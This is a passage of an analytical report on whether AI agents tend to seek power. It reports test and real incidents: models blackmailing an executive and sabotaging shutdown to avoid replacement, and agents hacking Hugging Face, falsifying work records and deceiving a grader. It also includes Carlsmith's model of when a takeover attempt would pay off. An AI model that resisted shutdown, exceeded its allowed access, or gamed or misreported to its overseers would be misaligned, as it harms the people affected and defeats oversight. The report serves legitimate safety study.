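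Avoiding shutdown also falls far short of taking over the world. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents that care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense, but their theorems do not prove this. An agent could seek power, as they define it, for a benign purpose such as saving the whales.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studied which means would be useful to an agent if we knew only that its desires were chosen at random. Thorstad and Tarsney report that he finds some means are convergent. For example, such agents may well tend to keep their options open. But he does not find a tendency to seek power in any sense that would threaten people. Disempowering humanity might even close off options, because it would leave an agent with fewer others to interact with. A tendency to choose paths with more options is also different from a tendency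 to make those options as secure as possible. Gallow concludes that predictions of dangerous power-seeking need more substantial assumptions about what the agents want and what they are like.

His point about interaction is less persuasive than the rest. An agent that ruled the world could keep as many people around as it liked, so the value of interacting with others is a better argument against exterminating humanity than against ruling it. But his demand for more assumptions is fair, and people who worry about AI have tried to meet it by pointing to ways training goes wrong.

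### From faulty training to dangerous goals

In one of Thorstad's examples, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it acquired the goal of collecting keys. When keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. These systems were very simple, but they show that an agent can do well by its developers' measure and still have a goal they didn't intend.

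Russell imagines a similar failure in a superintelligence asked to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks, it gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad doubts that such an intelligent system would misunderstand its task so crudely. He asked GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available, what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer with that goal. It listed sensible strategies, and when he suggested infecting everyone, it refused and gave the obvious moral reasons.

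That is good evidence that a model can correctly interpret a badly worded goal. It is much weaker evidence about what the model would do, since it can give an answer in a chat without having to act on it. Thorstad himself observes in the same discussion that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would hardly say so. A model with terrible goals might therefore give the same reply about the tumours as a model with excellent ones.

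Thorstad's other point is harder to answer. Almost every system will be misaligned to some extent. A system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. For the argument to work, a system must either give far too little weight to people losing control or give so much weight to something else that it outweighs that loss. Thorstad says that no known case of a goal going wrong in training comes close to this, and that more capable systems, trained on a wider range of situations, should make fewer such mistakes. However, the known cases come from systems that had no opportunity to disempower anybody, so they couldn't have shown how a system with that opportunity would weigh it.

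### What the thesis can predict

Tarsney's paper is partly a reply to Gallow and to Thorstad (2024), an earlier version of the critique in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He tries to find a version of instrumental convergence that is more general than Turner's and still true. His agents move through a finite decision tree, where some branches depend on their choices and others on chance. They maximize expected utility, which means they choose whatever gives the best average result by their own standards. Tarsney doesn't assume that they add up rewards along the way.

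Tarsney represents ignorance of an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. Every assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as the same values in a different order, and no range of utility functions gets a probability of zero just because it seems strange. He defines several kinds of power and shows that each is a convergent means, some more strongly than others.

He also proves that no convergent means, including power, can rank all the options an agent might have. For example, whether owning a shipping company gives someone more power than holding a seat in parliament depends on what that person wants to do. So in many situations, we can't predict which option an agent will take just from knowing that power is generally useful.

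The thesis becomes more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome it likes can do everything it could have done with less power, so an agent with almost any goal has a reason to prefer that position. The thesis is therefore more informative about future agents with an opportunity to take over than about today's agents, which mostly choose between different small advantages. A model's harmless behavior in an ordinary office task is weak evidence about what it would do with a real chance of ruling the world.

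But an agent may care about how it gets power as well as what it can do afterwards. If it does, absolute power doesn't make every outcome available, because an agent that has seized power can no longer bring about the outcome in which it didn't overthrow anybody. This is the same point as Thorstad's bank robbery example, on a larger scale. An agent with strong enough scruples would turn down absolute power even though it would find it extremely useful.

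Tarsney defends only part of the case for catastrophe. He says the rest requires that developers can't be confident they have trained the tendency to seek power out of an agent before deploying it, and that a superhuman agent that values power would be catastrophically dangerous. The claim about training depends partly on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goals, including good ones. Tarsney isn't sure how much weight to give the whole argument because he thinks it is unclear how hard alignment will be.

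A blogger who writes as Arepo (2026) is much less charitable. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo argues that people have used the term so loosely that it may never have made a meaningful prediction, and suspects that no definition can fix this. Arepo thinks even the most reasonable interpretation is a poor model of how AI behaves. The post groups the thesis with other sweeping predictions that people made before they had any evidence, and says most of them turned out to be wrong. Arepo says that people who work on AI safety and effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good, still rely on the thesis, often without noticing, and have used it to interpret events such as the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Arepo, who admits to not being an expert, fears that this may waste the movement's efforts and even help to justify warlike and nationalistic attitudes.

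Calling the thesis "incoherent" goes too far, because Turner and Tarsney each give a version that defines power and convergence precisely enough to prove things about them. But Tarsney's proof that options can't all be ranked by power partly supports Arepo's complaint about prediction. The thesis is also easy to defend against contrary evidence. An agent that takes extra access seems to confirm it, but if another agent declines, a believer can say that the agent wasn't capable enough or was waiting for a better opportunity. Either explanation might be true, but anyone using the thesis to make predictions should say in advance which agents will seek power, how much they will seek, and under what conditions.

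### Agents that do not maximize

Most of these formal results concern agents that consistently choose what is best for their goals. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doubts that useful AI systems have to be like that. She describes a spectrum that begins with an ordinary thermostat. A slightly better thermostat might adjust the heat more cleverly, and a better one still might also open and close the windows. Only a system near the far end has a use for unlimited power, such as one that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and eventually building a vast mining empire.

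No physical system is at the very end of the spectrum, because perfect maximizing requires more computation than any could carry out. Grace thinks there may be many useful systems that are even further from that end than people are. One such system could tidy a house by following an enormous number of rules about what to do in each situation. It would fairly reliably produce a tidy house without looking for new ways to do so, and its rules wouldn't lead it to improve itself. Other systems might make plans and forecasts to increase Walmart's profits without ever trying to manipulate everyone's brains, because their designers didn't give them that kind of behavior.

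Grace also questions the usual claim that the market will reward the most relentless agents. If maximizers tend to have disastrous side effects, customers have a reason to avoid them. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. The most profitable AI may be one that gets a lot done and mostly stays within its role. She adds that such an AI could still have more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm would fall on people other than the customer.

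Another argument for expecting maximizers is that an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent. Grace replies that an attempt to do this can fail. Her example is an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. To fix the inconsistency, it decides to value oranges and pears equally. But it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. She suspects that such attempts would usually help, but nobody has shown that they must produce a consistent maximizer.

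MIRI, by contrast, expects a superintelligence to pursue goals very persistently. A commenter on *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* argues that anything capable of long and complex tasks is a standard example of something that acts instrumentally. This argument has some merit. When Grace wrote, she could imagine a market made up mainly of systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to change the world. Developers have since built language models into agents that plan and carry out tasks, as Tarsney describes, and correct their plans when something goes wrong.

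But an agent can choose means well within a task without treating the whole world as a means. A system that books a trip has to find another flight when the airline cancels, but it doesn't need to control the airline. Longer and harder tasks might make agents more like Grace's mining thermostat, as the weak argument needs, but nobody can tell from the definition of an agent whether they will. For now, her objection gives us reason to think it less likely that power-seeking follows automatically from usefulness.

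### Pinker, Alexander and the drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker has a more basic objection, that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a craving for dominance. During a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he criticized people for "imagining that an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". The coffee robot has no such desire, and readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* replied that Pinker had misunderstood the argument and might not have read about instrumental convergence.

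The dispute resumed in September 2026, when the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined because he considers such debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stands by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, including the one in which a paperclip maximizer uses our bodies as raw material. He also objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extended from animals to people to an all-knowing AI. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

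Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. If later models keep improving, they will eventually be more intelligent than people. He notes that the models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in each skill. Psychologists have found a similar link between mental abilities in people and in rats. In 2022, Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failure to work out how many trophies were on a table. GPT-4 could do it, and Alexander says an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids.

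Alexander has clearly won the argument about capability, but that doesn't show that a more intelligent system would want to rule anybody. Intelligence makes an agent better at noticing that power would help and at getting it, but the reason to seek power has to come from the agent's goals. Pinker is right that a desire for dominance doesn't simply appear when a system becomes clever enough. Advocates of instrumental convergence agree, so this isn't an objection to their argument.

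Pinker's second article, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens by quoting against Alexander the end of the world in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write. A superintelligent AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons when people become "too much of an impediment". The AI in this story does so because it wants the land, not because it lusts for domination. One can reasonably doubt that a system would have goals that leave so little room for people, or that it would get the opportunity, but neither doubt depends on whether AI would behave like an alpha male.

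In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, Robbins (2026) awards points to both men and tells them that a machine wants nothing. In this comic summary, Pinker finds it reassuring that AI depends on people for chips and electricity, whereas Alexander expects people to hand over the power themselves. If an agent needs people to run the power stations, it has a good reason not to kill them and an equally good reason to find another way to run the stations.

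### When an attempt would be worth the risk

An agent that wants more power may still decide not to seek it. The standard takeover story avoids this problem by assuming the AI has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that people could not realistically resist. Carlsmith argues that the danger could begin earlier. He calls power-seeking "easy" when an agent has a plan that is very likely to succeed if it tries, and "non-easy" when success is more doubtful.

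Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to an agent, a failed one is worth 0, and continuing to behave well is worth c. If the agent cares only about results, it should attempt a takeover when the chance of success, p, is greater than c. An agent that expects to get 90% of what it wants by cooperating should therefore wait until its chance of success is above 90%. But if it expects its developers to retrain it tomorrow and puts c at 0.05, a 10% chance is enough to justify an attempt.

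Many people would hope that the agent also objects to the act itself. If this aversion lowers the value of an attempt by k, trying is worthwhile only when p is greater than c + k. If c is 0.3 and k is 0.8, p would have to exceed 1.1, which is impossible for a probability, so the agent will never try. Thorstad refuses to rob a bank for the same kind of reason, even if he could get away with it.

When seeking power is easy, the probability of success, p, is close to 1, so people have to rely on the agent's scruples or on its being very content with the way things are. When success is doubtful, they can also reduce p by watching the agent closely and limiting its access. Weaker agents are therefore safer on the whole, but one with little to lose may still try despite poor odds. An agent can also behave well for years because p is too low, then stop when its circumstances change.

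### Power-seeking by habit

The calculation assumes that the agent judges its own chances well. *Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) argues that real models may not, and that they may seek power for reasons other than its usefulness. One reason is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful behavior. If gaining access often helped during training, a model might make a habit of it, just as the agent with the chests came to like keys. The other reason is persona selection. Language models learn to imitate many kinds of characters, and training makes some of them more prominent. If a model takes on a character that likes power, it might seek power without first working out what the power is for.

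Taylor combines this with the fact that AI abilities are very uneven. Models can be excellent at contained tasks with checkable results, such as hacking, and bad at judging whether a step would help with a larger plan. Such a model could competently carry out every dangerous step of a takeover plan that had no plausible chance of success. An agent with better judgment would see that the plan was hopeless and not attempt it.

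Taylor therefore expects a dangerous period before rational power-seeking becomes a threat. He wants developers to pay more attention to option control, which means restricting what a model can do rather than shaping its motivations. This could also help them prepare for more capable models that seek power rationally.

Taylor's case avoids several of the objections to instrumental convergence. It doesn't require a maximizer, so Grace's tidy and limited systems could be dangerous if they had a habit of seeking power. It also doesn't depend on counting random goals. But a claim about habits applies only to particular models and the way companies train them. It gives no reason to expect almost every capable agent to seek power, and different training might remove the habit.

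Misguided attempts would also usually fail, and a failed takeover doesn't leave humanity permanently disempowered. Many would be warning shots that could make later mistakes easier to correct. But some attempts could cause irreversible damage before they fail. For example, an AI that releases a deadly virus as part of a hopeless plan could kill an enormous number of people without gaining lasting power.

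The same weakness in judgment may be protecting people from something worse, which is AI scheming, or secretly working towards goals of its own. williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, opposes a proposal to make AI better at the philosophical thinking needed for problems that nobody can settle by experiment or proof. williawa believes that current models are already somewhat misaligned, and that their weakness in this kind of reasoning is a large part of what stops them from scheming. The model that hacks recklessly in Taylor's account could also be one that reasons too poorly to scheme well. If both writers are right, better judgment would make such a model less likely to attempt a hopeless takeover and more likely to wait for one that could work.

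## What AI agents have done in tests and in real incidents

An agent that breaks into a stranger's server has sought power by the definition used here, because it has increased what it can do later. It might have done this for several reasons, which lead to different predictions about what it would do next. It may have been careless and never checked whether the server was part of its task. It may have imitated fiction, because its training data is full of stories about rogue AI and its situation resembled the start of one. Or it may have broken in to get a high score on a test.

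Researchers can partly separate these explanations by changing the situation and running the agent again. A careless agent should stop when it is clear that the server belongs to somebody else. An agent acting out a story should behave better in a dull, realistic setting. An agent that only pursues a score should stop seeking access that can't improve its score. The most worrying evidence would be agents that gather far more access than the task requires, keep it after the task ends, and hide it from people who could take it away.

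An agent can seek power to get a score, as instrumental convergence would suggest, though people often present score-seeking and power-seeking as alternatives. Knowing that an agent wants a score still helps predict where it would stop.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, has its own list of what an investigation should establish. According to the news site The Decoder, the list includes whether the agent took active steps to deceive people, whether copies of the model colluded, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior. So far, there is a good deal of public evidence about deception and collusion, and much less about the other two questions.

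### Blackmail and shutdown in the laboratory

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers. Each model handled the email of an imaginary company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to shut it down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

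The controls are more informative than these rates. The researchers varied two pressures: the threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new direction. Either pressure could produce misconduct, and when they removed both, the blackmail stopped. This counts against carelessness as the explanation, because we wouldn't expect a careless model to misbehave only when it had something to gain.

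It is harder to rule out that the model was imitating fiction. The emails present a threat together with the means of blackmail, a combination more typical of thrillers than of real offices. In a further test, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. A model that was only doing what it thought its testers wanted would presumably blackmail more often when it believed it was being tested. But the model could still have been playing the role that the story seemed to call for, and playing it more fully when it found the story convincing.

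The other dispute is about shutdown. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), of the nonprofit Palisade Research, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would cause the computer to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When told explicitly to allow the shutdown, it still did so in 7 of 100. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the models had received conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown. When they told the models that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. In Palisade's later tests, clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it in every model.

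The reply is a good argument against the idea that o3 was afraid to die. It is a weaker argument against Russell, because his coffee robot also resists shutdown only to finish its job. The reply does show that a plain instruction can often override the job, at least when the job is solving a few maths problems.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing spent several days breaking into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI then let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest public account of what the agents did.

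The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym, which measures skill at hacking. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to retrieve a secret string of characters using only that flaw. This is impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at about the same time and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But they all used the same internal store of software packages, and an agent that had concluded its task was impossible realized it could leave messages there. It posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages, and by July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

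Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct secret string for any of the tasks. They didn't submit it right away, because they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that a grader would read the record of their work and fail them if they had used a forbidden method. Much of what they did next, including the attack, was an attempt to learn about and deceive this grader. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the strings.

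Hundreds of agents divided up this work. One with a very large budget of computing time took over the notes of the agent that had started the message board, and issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. On July 10, another agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the rest. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to read data on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join in. About 700 eventually took part. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and gained complete control of at least one machine.

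The 700 agents are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they were copies of two models and were reading one another's posts. About 95% were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had not intended for the public and that the investigators call highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, though OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents that found the board were also unusual, since most had received impossible tasks and gone looking for a way to cheat. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it, but that isn't the rate for agents in general.

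### What the agents were after

The investigators could study the agents' motives because they had their chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. They used another AI model to classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
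| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60 of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and around 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and they suspect the two motives were often mixed.

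The 66 agents with a general interest in infrastructure or credentials come closest to the textbook idea of power-seeking, in which an agent gathers resources before it knows exactly what it will use them for. Many agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them, but hoped to find something interesting there and share it. This also resembles the habitual power-seeking that Taylor describes.

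But the agent that had issued so many assignments did not treat the access as a goal in itself. It sent other agents to check whether Hugging Face's servers were connected to the programs in the test, so that it could swap in easier versions. They found no connection, and it seems to have given up the attack. That is what an agent pursuing a score should do, whereas one seeking power over Hugging Face for later use would have kept its access.

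The agents were also surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves. Much of their research required an agent to run an experiment that would probably end that agent's run or ruin its chance of passing. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing time left and sometimes pressed them hard. One volunteer wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, then went ahead because the result would be valuable to many others. Another agent agreed to end its run early even though it still had a very large budget.

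This is evidence against the idea that every agent puts its own survival first. Many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the secret string too early, so they thought they had little to lose. An agent with poor prospects might attempt a takeover at bad odds for the same reason. Having little to lose doesn't explain all of the cooperation, though. Agents routinely shared discoveries that could not help with their own tasks, and some described this as altruism. A researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the sharing, but the investigation did not cover training.

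### What they knew and what they hid

Carelessness explains very little of this. The instructions clearly specified which flaw each agent had to use. The agents often wrote that they were doing something unintended, and Wijk and colleagues found none that decided hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that its task was impossible, its peers were also attacking, and it should continue.

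A few agents held back. One recognized the attack as malicious and stayed out. Another refrained from shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. An agent that proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset first sought the board's consent. Another agent vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a person, and the first agent accepted the veto. But such scruples rarely changed what an agent did. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

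At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own work, and about 7% falsified some entries. The falsified entries that investigators found were small tests that were easy to spot, and their stated purpose was to fool the automated grader. Agents often discussed how to get past automated security checks but rarely wrote about hiding from people.

That distinction is some evidence about motive, but it is only a limited comfort, because a person who investigates an incident reads the same records as an automated grader, and the method would work on either. The deception the investigators found was also the easiest to find. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would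 have caught them. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, because that was outside the agreed scope.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, other companies searched their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described three cases, and a longer assessment in September added a fourth. In each case, a Claude model was taking a hacking test with a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and it broke into real systems.

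In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that Mythos 5 then used to enter a real security company's database. Earlier, Mythos 5 had tried to use payment credentials and had searched for cryptocurrency because it needed to pay for a phone number to register an account. It was seeking money, a common example of a convergent means, for a minor purpose.

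Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It has since changed its mind and says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what it wrote. Its researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and edited the evidence in front of it. When they strengthened the evidence that the system was real, Mythos 5 was more likely to write that it might do real harm, but its behavior hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the task history, and these copies were much more likely to identify the system as real.

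These experiments are useful because they keep the model the same and change one thing at a time. They suggest that the model could interpret the evidence well enough but misread it when a correct reading would have got in the way of its task. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning" and uses "recklessness" for the willingness to risk harm for the sake of a task.

The other cases differ quite a lot. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a replica of it. When it eventually realized its mistake, it stopped at once, but it usually kept attacking when researchers reran it from earlier points. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It went ahead much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorized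 the attack, so this looks like ordinary carelessness. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task, and Anthropic has studied that case less closely.

Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between agents, and no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents. The company is judging its own models, though METR has agreed to conduct an independent investigation. Anthropic's account is more believable because it published the Mythos 5 transcript and because the account became harsher between July and September.

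### Whether the rates are falling

Anthropic found that Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30% of the time across this and similar tests. They also had the lowest rates of biased reasoning on a separate test that Anthropic had not used in training. Adding more alignment training exercises reduced biased reasoning, which may explain part of the improvement. However, Anthropic could not find a single root cause of the original behavior.

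The rate has fallen between these models on tests that imitate a known failure. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet. The earlier blackmail and shutdown figures don't show whether this trend began earlier, because those tests measured different behavior in different models. Meanwhile, the harm has grown, from alarming results in fictional offices in 2025 to agents inside the computers of real companies a year later.

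The rate also depends greatly on the denominator. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records in which a model might have reached the internet, and it found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,000. A much wider search of 481 million records found no further cases of similar severity, though it began by looking for signs of internet access and would have missed misconduct that left none. Mythos 5 therefore seldom did this overall but did it four times out of five when the circumstances were right, and a company that runs millions of agents will produce rare circumstances quite often.

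### Three readings of the incidents

Yudkowsky and colleagues describe the events at OpenAI as the rise and fall of several secret AI "civilizations", in which swarms of agents acquired resources and internet access, appointed leaders, and systematically investigated their own mortality. Most of this is accurate, and alarming, but the investigation of mortality was probably more practical than it sounds. Wijk and colleagues say that the agents kept logs of when their working environments crashed and restarted, and hoped that a restart would replace an impossible program with an easier one. When one agent volunteered to force a restart and never came back, the others warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. Survival mattered to them at least partly because an agent that has crashed can't finish its task.

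A second reading is that training rewarded these models for success and they pursued it too far. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists as lessons that reward hacking, or getting a good score by a route the developers didn't intend, is a common problem in training and testing, and that persistence is valuable but can make misalignment worse. *The Hugging Face Incident*, published in July on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gave a similar account, in which an AI tries to cheat on a test by breaking into the company that might have the answer key. The later investigation found that there were hundreds of agents and that they already had the answers, but it made the general explanation more convincing.

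A commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out that score-seeking is an inference, because nobody observed the agents' motive. The commenter adds that the path from score-seeking to lasting power-seeking and takeover is a coherent threat model, but that the incident did not establish it. That seems right, though the inference about motive is fairly strong here, because so many agents wrote about the scorer and the coordinating agent dropped a target that could not help with it. The rest of the path depends on what such an agent would do if controlling people were the surest way to a high score. These agents never had that option, but they did use methods far beyond what the test allowed, so one can't count on them to reject a method simply because it is unfamiliar or forbidden.

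On the third reading, the tests were at fault. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, large budgets and a shared system through which they could reach one another. Anthropic told its models that they were offline when they were not. In each case the instructions were to hack something, and the usual safeguards were off. Better isolation would have prevented the harm in these cases, as Anthropic says of its own. But flaws in the tests explain how the agents got the opportunity better than why they took it. In a separate incident, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorized actions. Impossible tasks also occur outside tests, because people assign them to each other every day, usually by accident.

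### The sceptics

Arepo objects to interpreting the Hugging Face attack through instrumental convergence and wants to replace the idea with a framework based more on how models actually behave. The incident gives this objection some support. Someone who knew only the theory might have predicted that agents would collect credentials and computing resources, but probably not that they would give up their own runs for strangers, veto an email on ethical grounds, or go to enormous trouble over a grader they had read about in a paper. Facts about how OpenAI trained these models would have been a better guide to those last three behaviors. Still, the theory was right about the credentials, and collecting them was the part that harmed another company.

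Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI and now teaches at Stanford, is more dismissive. In the interview *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he describes a public fear that AI systems will come alive, realize that people are exploiting them, and wipe out humanity, and calls it "complete and absolute nonsense." He wants the debate to focus on obvious, near-term risks. He takes agents more seriously than chatbots, which he compares to a dog that can bark but can't bite.

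The incidents support Kaplan on one point. The agents' recorded reasons for attacking Hugging Face mention no uprising or grievance against humanity, and show that they were trying to pass a test. But they broke into the company without any of the feelings Kaplan finds implausible, so his objection doesn't address the weak argument, for the same reason that Pinker's doesn't.

The software developer Armin Ronacher accepts more of the evidence. In *P(doom)* (2026), he doubts that we are anywhere close to a world in which an agent would break into the systems that run AI models and copy itself elsewhere to survive. Nothing in the published accounts of these incidents contradicts him. But he thinks such an escape is entirely possible, and that the main obstacle is probably the care companies take to protect their intellectual property. That is rather weak protection, because companies take this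 care for a reason other than safety.

### Which claims about power the evidence supports

Of the three claims Thorstad distinguishes, the least disputed is that power is useful. The incidents support this claim, since agents that had different programs to attack all found uses for the same credentials.

The incidents give moderate support to the claim that many agents would pursue power. The misconduct involved two OpenAI models and four Anthropic models, and Axios reports that Meta's models also hacked real systems during testing, so the problem isn't limited to one model or company. But the claim is about agents with a wide range of goals, and nearly all of these agents had the same goal, to pass a hacking test. The incidents are much weaker evidence of how an agent would behave when managing a warehouse or answering a company's mail.

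There is no direct evidence that any of these agents sought the permanent disempowerment of humanity, but none of them had a realistic chance to achieve it, so this isn't strong evidence against the claim. The attack on Hugging Face does look like a small, temporary version of the loss of control that no single agent plans. Most of the 700 agents arrived after others had opened the way, joined quickly, and had only a vague idea of what they would find.

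## How well people can steer AI systems

The companies whose agents broke into strangers' computers had put a lot of work into steering them, including training them to behave, and were still testing them when the break-ins happened. The break-ins are therefore evidence for estimating f, the chance that steering fails, at least for today's models. Developers rely mainly on four methods: training on feedback, written principles, tests before release, and monitoring of what a model does and writes.

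### Training on feedback

A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it a great deal of knowledge but no particular reason to be helpful or honest. Developers then show people pairs of its answers and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual formula linking the scores to the choices is:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

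If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. A two-point lead raises this to 88%. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. They usually penalize it for moving too far from its original behavior, because otherwise it tends to produce odd answers that the reward model scores highly but people don't like.

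AI feedback works in much the same way, except that another model grades the answers, often by comparing each one with a list of written principles. This is cheaper, and the model can read far more than any staff could. For programming tasks, the grader may be a program that checks whether the code passes its tests.

Good scores are evidence that a model behaves well, by the graders' standards, in situations like those it trained on. They are much weaker evidence of why it behaves well. A model that is honest only when somebody might check will score the same as one that values honesty, as long as both might be checked.

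Training can reward an agent for faking results. Suppose an agent can't finish a task, and can either admit this, for a score of 0, or fake a result. A fake scores 1 if it fools the grader and −k if the grader catches it. If the grader catches a fraction d of the fakes, faking scores (1 − d) − dk on average, which is more than admitting failure scores whenever d is below 1 / (1 + k). To keep training from teaching the agent to fake, the grader has to catch half the fakes if k is 1, but only one in ten if k is 9.

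Heavy penalties therefore help, but they also fall on honest work that the grader misjudges. Training also removes the most obvious fakes first, so the remaining ones are harder to spot on average, and d falls.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for this kind of behavior in its hacking tests. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat by going outside the task or breaking its rules. When researchers asked the models about it afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI doesn't assume that the models meant to deceive anyone, and some may have misunderstood the rules.

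Models' cheating rates did not rise or fall with their capability. AISI infers that the details of training matter a good deal, which is encouraging because developers can change them. But developers have known about such cheating for more than a year and haven't got rid of it.

### Written principles

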